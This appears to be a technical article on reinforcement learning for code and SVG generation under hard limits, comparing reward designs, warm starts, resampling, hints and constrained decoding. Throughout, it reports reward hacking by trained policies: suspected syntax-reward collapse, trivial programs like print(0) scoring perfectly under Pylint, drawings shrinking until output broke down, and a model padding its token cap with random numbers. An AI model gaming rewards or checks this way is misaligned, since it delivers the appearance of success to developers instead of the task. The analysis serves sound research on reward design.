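| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 88.4% | 84.8% | 65.2% | 70.1% |
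| Format | 88.4% | 84.1% | 62.2% | 64.0% |
| Syntax | 89.6% | 84.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
| Similarity | 86.6% | 84.1% | 68.9% | 64.0% |
| Static | 85.4% | 85.4% | 67.7% | 73.8% |
| Execution | 91.5% | 84.8% | 59.1% | 68.3% |

Each problem is worth 0.6 percentage points and each configuration had only one run, so most of the differences between rewards are too small to interpret. DiffuCoder's fall from 65.2% to 49.4% with the syntax reward is harder to dismiss because it amounts to 26 problems. Ouyang and colleagues suspect reward hacking, since code can parse without doing anything useful, but they didn't examine the programs to confirm it.

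The static reward can also be exploited. A program consisting of a one-line description followed by `print(0)` can get a perfect score from Pylint. Yet none of the four models collapsed under this reward. They may never have produced such programs, because they could already write sensible ones and the runs included a small penalty for moving away from a reference version of the model.

Summing rewards didn't reliably combine their benefits. With format and execution rewards summed, DiffuCoder scored 47.6%, lower than with either alone. Introducing the rewards one at a time worked better. Training moved from format to syntax, then static checks, then execution, each time after the average score on the current reward passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, DiffuCoder scored 64.6%, compared with 57.3% when the same four rewards were summed from the start. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 90.2% instead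 of 87.2%. But DiffuCoder was still slightly below its untrained score, and Qwen2.5-Coder had done better with the execution reward alone.

### When partial credit helps

Partial credit is most likely to help when full solutions are almost absent and the easiest way to earn the credit is also a step towards a full solution. Printing "0" is not such a step because the program contains nothing that a correct solution could build on. Compiling is a necessary step, but trivial programs compile too, and bonuses for compiling also failed in the training of Kevin, a model that writes GPU code.

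Partial credit for staying within hard limits can reward output that ignores the task. Suppose an SVG reward gives 0.2 for a file that parses, 0.4 if it is also under 10,000 bytes, 0.6 if it also uses only permitted elements, and the rest for matching the description. An empty drawing scores 0.6. If a policy's more detailed drawings often break a limit, it may learn to draw almost nothing.

Massoudi and colleagues tested partial credit for breaking hard limits directly. Their usual reward paid nothing for the quality of a solution that violated a constraint. In the alternative, a solution with quality q and v violations earned

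R = max(0, min(1, q − 0.15 × v))

A solution with a quality of 0.9 and two violations therefore earned 0.6, more than a valid solution with a quality of 0.5. The easiest way to earn a high reward was to pursue quality and accept some violations, and the share of problems with a valid solution fell from 97.8% to 57.4%, averaged over three runs.

The partial credit was also barely needed. Under the usual reward, 86% of groups of 64 rollouts already contained at least one valid solution, and the average number per group rose from 23 early in training to 51 late. A developer should therefore measure how often full successes occur before adding partial credit.

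If outputs that meet the limit are too rare, it is safer to give failures negative rewards, with worse failures scoring lower. Massoudi and colleagues included a small term like this in both versions of their reward. It deducted 0.03 per violation, up to a maximum of 0.2, and added 0.3 only when there were no violations. Until the deduction reached its maximum, a failure with fewer violations scored higher than an otherwise equal one with more. For the SVG files, the developer could deduct a little for each banned element. Removing one would then raise the reward slightly, and removing the last would make the file eligible for the task reward.

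An empty file would still avoid every deduction, so the task reward for a legal drawing has to be large enough to justify risking a violation. Before training, the developer can write the shortest output that earns each bonus or avoids each penalty and score it with the full reward function. If any of these outputs scores higher than the policy's genuine attempts do on average, training is likely to push the policy towards it.

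## Getting the first passing samples

A developer can make passing samples more common without changing the reward. Unlike rewarding intermediate results, this gives the policy no new bonus to exploit. Some methods for doing this need examples of good output, some need more computing time, and some work only if the policy already passes occasionally.

### Starting from good examples

A *warm start* is supervised training on good examples before reinforcement learning begins. When the output has a hard limit, every example has to pass the checker as well as complete the task, because the policy will also imitate any violations.

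In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a warm start matters. Their method, RLRF (Reinforcement Learning from Rendering Feedback), trains a model to write SVG code that reproduces a given picture. A program renders each rollout, and the reward combines pixel similarity, content similarity and code compactness.

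The main experiments used Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that accepts images. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the warm start took 1.7 million pairs of images and SVG files and about four days on 64 GPUs. Reinforcement learning then ran for 500 steps, with 32 images per step and 64 rollouts per image, and took about three days on 32 GPUs. An ablation tested each stage alone:

| Training | Pixel error (lower is better) | Similarity of content (higher is better) |
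| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.10 | 78.00 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.23 | 81.12 |
| Warm start only | 8.60 | 93.00 |
| Warm start, then reinforcement learning | 4.42 | 96.12 |

Reinforcement learning helped from either starting point, but without the warm start it left more than three times as much error. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that the untrained model didn't know SVG well enough to choose suitable shapes, so its rollouts rarely contained anything worth reinforcing. The warm start used more than twice the GPU time of reinforcement learning, so the two runs didn't use equal compute. RLRF's reward is graded, so even poor drawings differed in reward. With a pass-or-fail reward, reinforcement learning alone would probably have done worse.

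A warm start isn't always necessary. The same researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to draw SVGs from text descriptions by reinforcement learning alone, using about 16,000 captions and no example drawings, and its drawings came to match the prompts. The model could presumably write usable SVG before this training.

If no suitable files exist, the policy can generate them. Sana and colleagues describe RAFT, a method that samples many answers, keeps those with the highest reward and trains on them with supervised fine-tuning. At the joint pass rate of 0.81% from the earlier example, getting 1,000 passing drawings takes about 123,000 samples. Like filtering finished files, this method favours plain drawings.

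### More rollouts and more varied ones

In shorter tests with the 3-billion-parameter model, Rodriguez and colleagues found that results improved steadily as they raised the number of rollouts per image from 8 to 64, with no sign of levelling off. A step with 64 rollouts produces eight times as many drawings as a step with 8, so the benefit per step may not hold per hour of computing.

They also varied the *sampling temperature*, which controls how often the policy picks less likely tokens. A temperature T turns each token's probability p into p^(1/T), and the sampler rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 1.2 raises the less likely one to about 14%. Raising the temperature made the rollouts more varied and improved training up to about 1.2, above which the outputs degenerated. The main runs used 1.1.

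A hard limit on syntax leaves less room to raise the sampling temperature. Suppose each token has a one in a thousand chance of making a file malformed. A 1,000-token file then parses about 37% of the time. If a higher temperature doubles the error rate, only about 14% of files parse, and the extra variety may lose more passing samples than it adds.

### Easier prompts first, or a looser limit

A *curriculum* orders the training material by difficulty. To build one over tasks, the developer samples perhaps 16 drawings per prompt and records how many pass. Training begins with prompts that the policy sometimes passes, such as "a red circle on white". About every hundred steps, the developer measures the pass rates again and adds prompts whose rates have risen.

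Starting with easy prompts works only if they teach what the hard ones require. Simple drawings can teach a policy to close its tags and avoid style elements, but not to fit a crowded street within 10,000 bytes, because a drawing like a red circle never comes near that limit.

The measured gain from a curriculum is small. In GHPO, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems of medium difficulty and then on harder ones. With this curriculum, the model averaged 0.415 on six benchmarks, compared with 0.409 for ordinary GRPO on the mixed problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the curriculum lowered the score from 0.353 to 0.323. Liu and colleagues suspect that a curriculum needs a finer division by difficulty, which is hard to make reliably.

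The developer can also keep the same prompts and tighten the limit gradually. Suppose the policy's drawings of a crowded street have a median size of 20,000 bytes and almost none is under 10,000. The first limit is 20,000 bytes, so about half the rollouts pass and nearly every group of eight is informative. Once 80% pass, the developer lowers the limit to the new median, repeating this until the limit reaches 10,000 bytes. If each round lowers the median by 15%, this takes five rounds.

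With a limit that tightens during training, each rollout still gets a pass or a fail, unlike partial credit, where an oversized file can receive some reward under the final rule. But the early rounds reinforce files that the real system would reject, so the run has to continue for some time at the real limit, and the developer should log compliance with that limit from the start. An allowlist can tighten similarly, by banning one more element in each round. There is little direct evidence on how well a tightening limit works for code.

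### Skipping or resampling groups that fail

A trainer can skip groups that provide no learning signal. Zhang and colleagues describe DAPO, a variant of GRPO, as discarding groups whose rollouts all pass or all fail and sampling more prompts to replace them. This wastes computing time and leaves out the prompts that the policy can't yet pass.

*Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared DAPO with GRPO on mathematics. DAPO raised average pass@1 from 34.76% to 44.45% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 43.99% to 45.40% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training took an average of 6.75 days with DAPO and 6 days with GRPO. DAPO also changes the clipping rule and the treatment of overlong answers, so these gains can't be credited to skipping alone.

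Training can retry a failed prompt instead of skipping it. Tang and colleagues tested the simplest version, which samples eight more answers whenever the first eight fail. Pass@1 rose to 36.47% for the smaller model but fell to 41.72% for the larger one. The extra samples come from the same policy, so they help mainly on prompts that it nearly passes. At a pass rate of 0.81%, going from 8 to 16 rollouts raises the chance of at least one pass only from 6% to 12%.

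Zhang and colleagues' method, AERO, allocates the extra samples more selectively. It starts with eight rollouts per prompt, then gives prompts with no success two more at a time until one passes or the batch's budget runs out. This raised the share of prompts with at least one success by 26%. AERO used about 48% less computation than GRPO with the same total rollout budget, and its test results were as good or slightly better. Most of the saving comes from another part of the method, which updates the policy on an average of 4.6 rollouts per prompt instead of 16, so the saving is little evidence of the value of resampling.

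Prompts that still have no success get an unusual treatment. With c successes in n rollouts, AERO estimates the pass rate as

(c + 1) / (n + 2)

After 16 failures, the estimated mean reward is 1/18 instead of 0. Every failure falls below that mean and gets a negative advantage, so the group changes the policy again. But the update only makes the sampled outputs less likely, including near misses.

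### Hints in the prompt

Adding part of a worked solution to the prompt may help the policy pass a problem it otherwise can't. In GHPO, the trainer first samples eight answers to the plain problem. It appends the first 25% of a worked solution only if all eight are wrong. If the policy still finds no correct answer, later stages use 50% and then 75%.

On the harder training set, GRPO averaged 0.409 and the curriculum averaged 0.415. Adding a fixed 50% hint to the curriculum's hard problems raised its average to 0.422, while GHPO, which uses adjustable hints, averaged 0.442. Later in training, about 60% of the problems in a batch still needed a hint.

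GHPO gives no hints in its first 20 steps, because many early failures are only formatting errors, such as an answer outside the required box. With hard limits, it is also easy to mistake a formatting error for a lack of skill. If a policy draws well but puts its file in the wrong place, giving it a quarter of a finished drawing as a hint doesn't address the error.

GHPO needs a worked solution for every difficult prompt. For SVG, the solution is a legal drawing, so a developer who can provide hints could also use the same files for a warm start. The update raises the probability of good answers to the *hinted* prompt, but users will send prompts without hints, so the training helps them only if the skill carries over.

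Tang and colleagues avoid both problems with LTE (Learning to reason from Trial and Error), which builds hints from the policy's own failures. If all eight responses hit the token cap, LTE prompts the policy again with an instruction to think concisely. If some responses finished, the second prompt lists their wrong answers as ones to avoid. Correct answers from the second round replace some of the failures from the first, and the update makes these correct answers more likely in response to the original prompt, without the hint.

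LTE raised pass@1 from 34.76% to 39.62% for the smaller model and from 43.99% to 49.01% for the larger. Training took an average of 7.5 days, compared with 6 for GRPO. When Tang and colleagues stopped LTE early to match GRPO's training time, it was still ahead by about five points on both models. Removing the request for concise thinking lowered the larger model's score by almost two points, to 47.19%.

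The experiments covered only mathematics and science questions with short answers. Tang and colleagues expect coding to require changes, perhaps a summary of each failed attempt instead of a list of answers. A checker for hard limits already produces such a summary if it records why it rejected each attempt. A second prompt could include these reasons, for example that the first file had 14,200 bytes or contained a style element.

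### Learning from failed rollouts

In *Learning from Failures*, Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) train the policy to repair its own attempts. At each step, their method, CIPO (Correction-Oriented Policy Optimization), samples eight answers to each of 128 questions. It also builds 128 correction prompts, each containing a question and an earlier attempt, and samples eight answers to each. The same check scores both sets of answers, and the trainer compares each answer only with others to the same prompt.

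For a hard limit, a correction prompt might contain the moon drawing with its banned style element, which the policy can fix by moving the colour into the circle's fill attribute. A policy that rarely writes a legal drawing from scratch may make this repair quite often, and the group then contains both passes and failures. A drawing with a hundred violations is harder to repair, so the repair success rate distinguishes near misses from drawings that are far from legal, even though all of them receive the same zero reward.

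Some correction prompts contain correct attempts, and the policy receives an extra penalty if it turns one into a wrong answer. With this penalty, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 64.38% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 59.83% for GRPO. Removing the penalty lowered the average to 57.41%, below that of GRPO.

CIPO generates about twice as many answers per step as ordinary GRPO, so Ren and colleagues also gave GRPO twice as many questions. These are the results for Seed-Coder-8B, a model that writes code:

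| Training | Average on two coding benchmarks | Pass@8 on LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 52.84% | 32.33% |
| GRPO, twice as many questions | 52.63% | 32.98% |
| CIPO | 54.27% | 37.53% |

The gain on first attempts is modest. The larger gain in pass@8 suggests that the policy found solutions to more problems, which matters more when successes are rare.

CIPO, however, selects questions with a moderate pass rate first and uses others only if there are too few. Removing this preference lowered the mathematics average to 60.98%. CIPO isn't designed for prompts that always fail, so a developer would have to select them deliberately to get a stalled run learning again, and these experiments don't show how well that works.

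### Blocking tokens that break the rules

*Constrained decoding* prevents violations while the policy writes. Before each new token, a parser reads the text so far and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid file. The sampler sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. As *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out, this requires access to the model's token probabilities. Some commercial services don't provide them, but a developer training the model has them.

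A *grammar* gives the parser its rules, for example that a drawing consists of elements and that an element is a `rect`, a `circle` or a `path`. The main practical difficulty, according to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), is that a model's tokens don't line up with the grammar's symbols. One token might contain only the `ci` of `circle`, while another contains `"/>`, which ends both an attribute and an element. The parser has to handle every such fragment and combination.

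Constrained decoding can guarantee a limit that a program can track as the file is written, such as an allowlist of elements and attributes. A byte limit can work too, if the sampler counts bytes and always leaves enough room for the closing tags. Repeating an attribute within an element makes an SVG file malformed, but an ordinary grammar can't easily prevent this because it depends on everything already written in the tag. A grammar also can't rule out words drawn as curves.

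The guarantee also covers only files that the policy finishes before it reaches the token cap.

### How blocking distorts the output

Ideally, a constraint would remove the invalid outputs and leave the relative probabilities of the valid ones unchanged. *AdapTrack* (2025) states this as

P(s | valid) / P(s′ | valid) = P(s) / P(s′)

for any two valid outputs s and s′. Blocking one token at a time doesn't achieve this. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates the problem with a model that writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely. The grammar accepts the 16 strings that start with 1, but only one that starts with 0, namely 00000. Each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17. But the first digit is still 0 half the time, and after that the sampler permits only zeros. So 00000 appears with a probability of 1/2, and each of the others with 1/32.

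This happens because the sampler chooses a beginning without accounting for how little of what usually follows is valid. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) shows that this makes originally improbable outputs more likely. In an SVG file, the policy might begin the attribute `style="fill:ivory"` with the token `st`. The grammar permits that token because the valid attribute `stroke` starts the same way. The grammar then blocks `yle`, and the policy continues with `roke`. The resulting file is valid, but the moon has an ivory outline and a black fill.

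Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, document the same kind of error in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. Their constraint didn't support calls to functions defined later in the program. In one program, the model had written `is` and would have continued with `isPalindrome`, which it defined later. The constraint steered it to `isNaN`, a built-in function with a different purpose. The program compiled but gave wrong answers.

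Such false rejections were common. Without the constraint, a 2-billion-parameter model wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the constraint's checker rejected 982 of them, or 23%. Across six models, the constraint lowered the share of problems solved in nearly every setting. Qwen2.5-32B solved 82.3% of the problems in a TypeScript version of HumanEval without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

A grammar that covers the whole language gives better results. Biagiola and colleagues wrote one for TOML, a simple format for configuration files, and then made a second version that banned a single harmless feature, the optional space before an equals sign. These are the shares of files that exactly matched the reference:

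| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | No space before "=" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the weakest model most, so constrained decoding may help a policy that rarely passes. But the largest model ran out of time or tokens on 97% of attempts when one space was banned. If a hard limit forbids something that the policy habitually writes, constrained decoding may do more harm than good until a warm start has changed that habit.

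### Training on constrained rollouts

A sampler that enforces the limits is attractive for reinforcement learning because it raises the pass rate. In the earlier example with three limits and a task requirement, it would raise the share of informative groups from 6% to 94% if 30% of drawings still matched their descriptions. The true figure would probably be lower because of the distortion.

However, the policy may not learn to comply, because every finished rollout is legal and the reward never favours legal drawings over illegal ones. The developer may therefore have to keep the constraint in place after training.

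The choice of probabilities used in the update also affects what the policy learns. Suppose the policy gives 98% of its probability to blocked tokens, 1.5% to one permitted token and 0.5% to another. After rescaling, the two permitted tokens have 75% and 25%, which hides how unlikely both were. If the grammar permits only one token, its rescaled probability is always 1, so the policy learns nothing about that choice from an update that uses the rescaled value.

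*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) samples rollouts under a grammar, but scores them and updates the policy using the model's original probabilities, which aren't rescaled to the permitted tokens. This can move probability from blocked tokens to permitted ones. But the update has no net effect on the probability of a choice that all the rollouts share, so training favours the better legal outputs rather than legality itself.

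The method doesn't need correct answers. Its reward combines two scores from a frozen copy of the original model: how likely the output is given the input, and how likely the input is given the output. Tuccio and colleagues tested it on translating English into written sign-language notation, classifying scientific abstracts and finding names in text, with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Under the same grammar, the trained models scored 9.8 points higher on average than the untrained ones. Each new grammar requires another training run, and the experiments didn't include programming languages.

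GrammarRL's ablations also show that a poor reward can make a model's answers worse even when a grammar keeps them valid. With the grammar applied throughout, using only the first score as the reward lowered the smallest model's result on classifying abstracts from 0.384 to 0.288, and using only the second lowered it to 0.309. Using both raised it slightly, to 0.394.

Biagiola and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to fit a type-checking constraint on their output. They chose problems on which fewer than 10% of a model's programs passed the type checker, then applied GRPO with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 otherwise. On HumanEval, the share of programs generated without the constraint that passed the checker rose from 72% to 92%. With the constraint on, the share of problems that Qwen2.5-32B solved rose from 72.3% to 77.6%. But without the constraint, the 2-billion-parameter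 model's share fell from 35.7% to 32.8%, probably because the reward didn't depend on whether the programs worked. The test set included the training problems, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

Constraining the form of the output can't rule out useless files, such as an empty drawing, and a byte counter can even cause them. When few bytes remain, the sampler permits only closing tags, so a drawing that begins with 200 stars may end before the model draws the moon. The task reward still has to distinguish that file from a complete picture.

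### Choosing a remedy

The measured gains come from different models and tasks, mostly mathematics, so they don't show which remedy is best. Their requirements are easier to compare:

| Remedy | What it requires | Can it help if the policy never passes? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warm start | Legal, good examples and supervised training | Yes |
| More rollouts or resampling | More generation | No |
| Easier prompts first | Prompts of graded difficulty, some of which the policy passes | Only if the skill carries over |
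| Looser limit first | A limit that the developer can tighten gradually | Yes, if the limit is the obstacle |
| Skipping failed groups | Enough other prompts with mixed results | No |
| Partial solutions as hints | A worked solution for each hard prompt | Yes |
| Hints from failures | A short description of what went wrong | Sometimes |
| Correcting failures | About twice the generation, and attempts close to passing | Sometimes |
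| Constrained decoding | A grammar that accepts everything legitimate | Yes for form, no for the task |

A warm start is the obvious first choice when good examples are available. If the policy already passes a few percent of the time, extra rollouts or resampling may be enough, and neither needs new data. If a single limit causes most of the failures, it makes sense to loosen or enforce that limit first.

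A developer could also combine these remedies by generating legal drawings with a constrained sampler, keeping those that match their descriptions, and using them for a warm start. At the 30% match rate assumed above, collecting 1,000 examples would take about 3,300 samples instead of 123,000. The policy would then learn to write legal files itself, and reinforcement learning could continue without the constraint.

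## Limits on output size

A pass-or-fail reward for staying within 10,000 bytes, like the size term in Ansah's reward, does not depend on how far a file is from the limit. The policy therefore learns about size only from groups that contain some files within the limit and some over it.

How often such groups occur depends on how much the file sizes vary. Suppose the sizes for one prompt follow a normal distribution with a mean of 9,500 bytes and a standard deviation of 500. About 16% of files are too big, and about 75% of groups of eight contain both legal and oversized files. Training then lowers the mean, which gives the policy a safety margin even though legal files earn no extra reward for being smaller. At a mean of 8,500 bytes, only about 1% of groups contain an oversized file, and the pressure to shrink files almost disappears.

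A policy that starts far outside the limit gets little guidance from the reward toward writing shorter files. If its files average 30,000 bytes with a standard deviation of 5,000, only about one in 30,000 is within the limit, and the reward is no higher for a 25,000-byte file than for a 35,000-byte one.

### Rewards that change with length

The simplest way to rank two oversized files is a straight line. Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training*, trained a network to write programs in BF, a language with only eight commands. To get short programs, they added a bonus of

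1 − L / L_max

where L is the program's length and L_max is the longest program allowed. Each character removed raises the reward by the same amount, whether the program is close to the maximum or almost empty.

A ramp leaves short outputs alone and penalises only those close to the limit. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, add this penalty to the reward for a correct answer:

- 0 if L is at most L_max − L_ramp
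- −(L − (L_max − L_ramp)) / L_ramp if L is between that point and L_max
- −1 if L is greater than L_max

In their training on mathematics problems, the length penalty rises from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480, where generation stops. Before the penalty, a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer that ends just before the cap still earns about 0, more than a short wrong one.

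Rodriguez and colleagues, who trained models to reproduce pictures as SVG code, compare each file with the original SVG, which has length L_ref:

R = 1 − (max(0, L − L_ref/2) / L_ref)²

Clipping keeps the result between −1 and 1. A file of up to half the reference length earns 1, a file of the reference length earns 0.75, and a file one and a half times as long earns 0. Files longer than about 1.9 times the reference length earn −1.

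Other developers worry about outputs that are too short. In *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to turn Singapore's building regulations into code skeletons, which contain the names and nesting of classes and functions but no working code. Their reward subtracts 3 if the output has fewer than 100 tokens and its length differs from the reference by more than 25 tokens.

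The table scores four SVG files by length alone. It assumes a limit of 10,000 bytes, a reference file of 8,000 bytes, a straight line that reaches zero at 50,000, a ramp that starts at 8,000, and a floor of 1,000 bytes with a tolerance of 250:

| File | Pass-or-fail | Straight line | Ramp | Quadratic | Floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 bytes, nearly empty | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | −3 |
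| 9,000 bytes | 1 | 0.82 | −0.50 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 10,001 bytes | 0 | 0.80 | −1.00 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 50,000 bytes | 0 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

Every method except the floor gives the nearly empty file the highest score, either alone or tied. Only the straight line and the quadratic penalty rank the 10,001-byte file above the 50,000-byte one, and the quadratic penalty is flat above about 15,300 bytes, so it gives files of 20,000 and 50,000 bytes the same score. Neither method works as a hard limit, because the reward barely changes as a file crosses 10,000 bytes.

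The ramp suits DAPO because generation stops where the ramp ends, so no response can be longer. For a limit on file size, the ramp has the same weakness as the pass-or-fail reward, since all oversized files score −1. It also penalises some files within the limit. If a quality score between 0 and 1 is added, a 9,000-byte drawing of quality 0.9 gets a total of 0.4, less than a 7,000-byte drawing of quality 0.5. This discourages the policy from using the last 2,000 bytes, though that may be acceptable for the sake of a safety margin.

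A developer who wants to guide the policy towards a hard limit could put the slope outside it:

- R = q if the file has at most 10,000 bytes
- R = −0.5 − 0.5 × min(1, (L − 10,000) / 40,000) if it is larger

Here q is the quality score. A 50,000-byte file earns −1, a 30,000-byte file −0.75 and a 10,001-byte file about −0.5, so smaller files now score higher in a group where every file is oversized. Every legal file still outranks every illegal one, and shrinking a file that already fits earns nothing. None of the works above tested this reward shape. Its main weakness is that quality doesn't count above the limit, so a policy that starts there will learn to simplify its drawings before it learns to draw well in fewer bytes. The negative rewards also shrink the differences between legal drawings in mixed groups, as in the earlier example with seven legal drawings and one rejection.

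GRPO's original formula averages over the tokens of each rollout before it averages over rollouts, so each token in a 5,000-token file has a fifth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token file. Oversized files are the longest, so a penalty acts most weakly on each of their tokens. Yu and colleagues noticed that very long responses often contained gibberish and repetition, and that this averaging did too little to suppress them. They gave every token in the batch the same weight instead. Accuracy rose by only one percentage point, but response length grew more steadily.

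### Drawings that shrank until generation broke down

In one of Rodriguez and colleagues' experiments, the quadratic penalty led the model to write shorter and shorter SVG files until generation broke down and the output became unusable.

They explain that files below half the reference length "still receive increasingly higher rewards", which encouraged the model to keep shrinking them. Their published formula doesn't do this. Below half the reference length, the term max(0, L − L_ref/2) is 0, so the reward is exactly 1. For a reference of 1,000 tokens, the rewards are:

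| Length in tokens | 1,500 | 1,000 | 750 | 600 | 500 | 250 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | 0 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the formula, the incentive to shorten a file shrinks as the file approaches half the reference length and disappears at that point. The files still ended up shorter than half, so either the training code differed from the formula or something else shortened them.

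Random variation in file length could have contributed, but the effect is weak. If a policy's files average half the reference length, the longer ones lose a little reward and the shorter ones lose none, so the average length drifts down. However, a 600-token file earns only 0.01 less than a 500-token one, and the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a step that might have magnified the difference.

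A stronger possibility is that the policy receives the picture but not the length of its reference. Two similar pictures might have references of 500 and 2,000 tokens because one author wrote more concisely. If the policy writes about 1,000 tokens for each, the reward pushes it to write less for the first picture, down to 250 tokens. For the second picture, 1,000 tokens and 250 tokens both earn the full length reward. The policy could therefore learn to write less in general without losing any length reward on either picture, even though 250 tokens is only an eighth of the second reference.

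The length term never rewards a longer file, so only the rewards for visual similarity can counteract it. If the drawings become so poor that they all score about the same, those rewards no longer do so. A penalty for moving away from the starting model might have slowed the decline, but the main experiments didn't use one. The description of the collapse includes no file lengths or reward curves, so the cause can't be determined from it.

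Rodriguez and colleagues first tried a fixed reward of −1 for any file below half the reference length. A file of exactly half the reference length gets the highest reward, 1, but a file one token shorter gets −1. A policy can't control its length that precisely. If its file lengths have a standard deviation of 5% of the reference length, the best average is about 64% of the reference length, which is high enough that few files fall below half.

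Rodriguez and colleagues had more success with a small weight on the length reward, which started at 0.1 and rose gradually. Cutting a file from the reference length to half gains 0.25 with a weight of 1, but only 0.025 with a weight of 0.1, so even a slight loss of visual similarity outweighs the gain. The policy then has time to learn to draw before the pressure to be brief becomes strong. They report that after sufficient training, the model no longer tended to write files that were too short.

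Shi and colleagues also saw outputs collapse when they removed their floor and a penalty for invalid Python. After about 1,000 steps, the model wrote malformed definitions such as `defcheck_door_width(width):`, with no space after `def`, and very short outputs with one function containing only `pass`. They removed both penalties together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the floor contributed.

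The remaining reward may have encouraged short outputs. It divides the number of definitions that the output shares with the reference by the number that appear in either. If the reference has ten definitions, an output with two correct definitions and 20 invented ones earns 2/30, or about 0.07, while an output with only one correct definition earns 1/10. Before reinforcement learning, the model invented an average of 21.6 classes or functions per output, so it could have easily scored higher by deleting nearly everything.

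A floor makes this harder, but it measures length rather than content. A model could still avoid the penalty by writing one function followed by a hundred tokens of comments, or by writing 101 tokens for a regulation that needs 2,000.

### Penalising length or removing padding

A length penalty makes no distinction between useful and useless code. In Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026), in *IR4RL*, the reward identifies which parts of an SVG file improve the picture. The method renders the unfinished drawing after each command, such as a line or a curve, and compares it with the target. If F_j is the similarity after command j, the command's contribution is

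Δ_j = F_j − F_(j−1)

A petal in the right place has a positive contribution, a shape that covers part of the moon has a negative one, and a line that repeats an earlier line exactly has a contribution of about zero. These differences have the same form as Ng and colleagues' potential-based bonuses, which can help here because the trainer credits individual tokens. The advantage of token t is

A_t = A_outcome + α × (sum over later commands j of λ^d × Δ_j)

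where A_outcome is the usual GRPO advantage for the finished picture and d is the number of tokens from t to the end of command j. Kaduri and colleagues used α = 10 and λ = 0.9. With that λ, a token seven places before the end of a command gets about half the credit for its effect, and a token 22 places before gets about a tenth.

They started from OmniSVG-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model already trained on SVG files, and tested it on illustrations and icons:

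| Training | Illustrations: mean tokens | Illustrations: pixel error | Icons: mean tokens | Icons: pixel error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 11,300 | 5.11 | 8,400 | 5.80 |
| Reward for the finished picture | 5,700 | 5.08 | 3,600 | 4.12 |
| Reward for each command's contribution | 3,500 | 2.27 | 2,800 | 2.20 |
| Both | 2,500 | 1.17 | 2,100 | 1.23 |

Although none of these rewards measures length, rewarding only the finished picture roughly halved the length of the illustrations, and the combined reward cut it by 78%. The original model often repeated commands without improving the drawing, so much of the size problem came from poor quality. Quality largely levelled off at about 4,000 tokens, so the limit of about 15,000 tokens in the main tests brought little further benefit.

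Before reinforcement learning, Rodriguez and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model wrote files that averaged about 2,800 tokens more than the references, and afterwards the excess was 248. The quadratic penalty probably caused only part of that reduction, since OmniSVG had a reduction without a length reward.

Kaduri and colleagues then added the quadratic penalty to the reward for the finished picture, with weights of 0.3, 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 relative to a visual weight of 1. A moderate penalty shortened the files and improved several quality measures. Stronger penalties shortened them further but made the drawings much worse. At every weight, including those that produced shorter files, the drawings were worse on all six quality measures than those from the combined reward without a length penalty.

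The harm from large weights follows from the formula. The visual score runs from −1 for a blank drawing to 1 for a perfect one. With a length weight of w, a perfect copy as long as the reference earns 1 + 0.75w, and a blank file earns −1 + w. The blank file therefore earns more when w is greater than 8, as it was for the two largest weights in the experiment. A perfect copy at half the reference's length would still earn more than either, but a policy may never find one.

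The combined approach requires many more renderings, which take up about half of each training step. When Kaduri and colleagues stopped its training early to match the training time of the simpler reward, its illustrations averaged 2,400 tokens with a pixel error of 1.22, both still far better than with the simpler reward. The approach also worked for TikZ, a language for scientific diagrams, where the average length fell from 1,300 tokens to 600. It only works for code that can be rendered while incomplete, which rules out many ordinary programs.

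### A model that filled its token cap

*A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, a blog post, describes a run that failed in the opposite direction. The task was to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters, so it didn't involve code. The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with groups of eight, and the reward was

R = −|20 − number of characters|

A response of exactly 20 characters earned 0, the highest possible reward. But the model learned to fill all 256 tokens it was allowed with random numbers. All eight responses then had the same length and the same reward, so every advantage was zero and the model stopped improving. This happened before training had covered 1% of the dataset.

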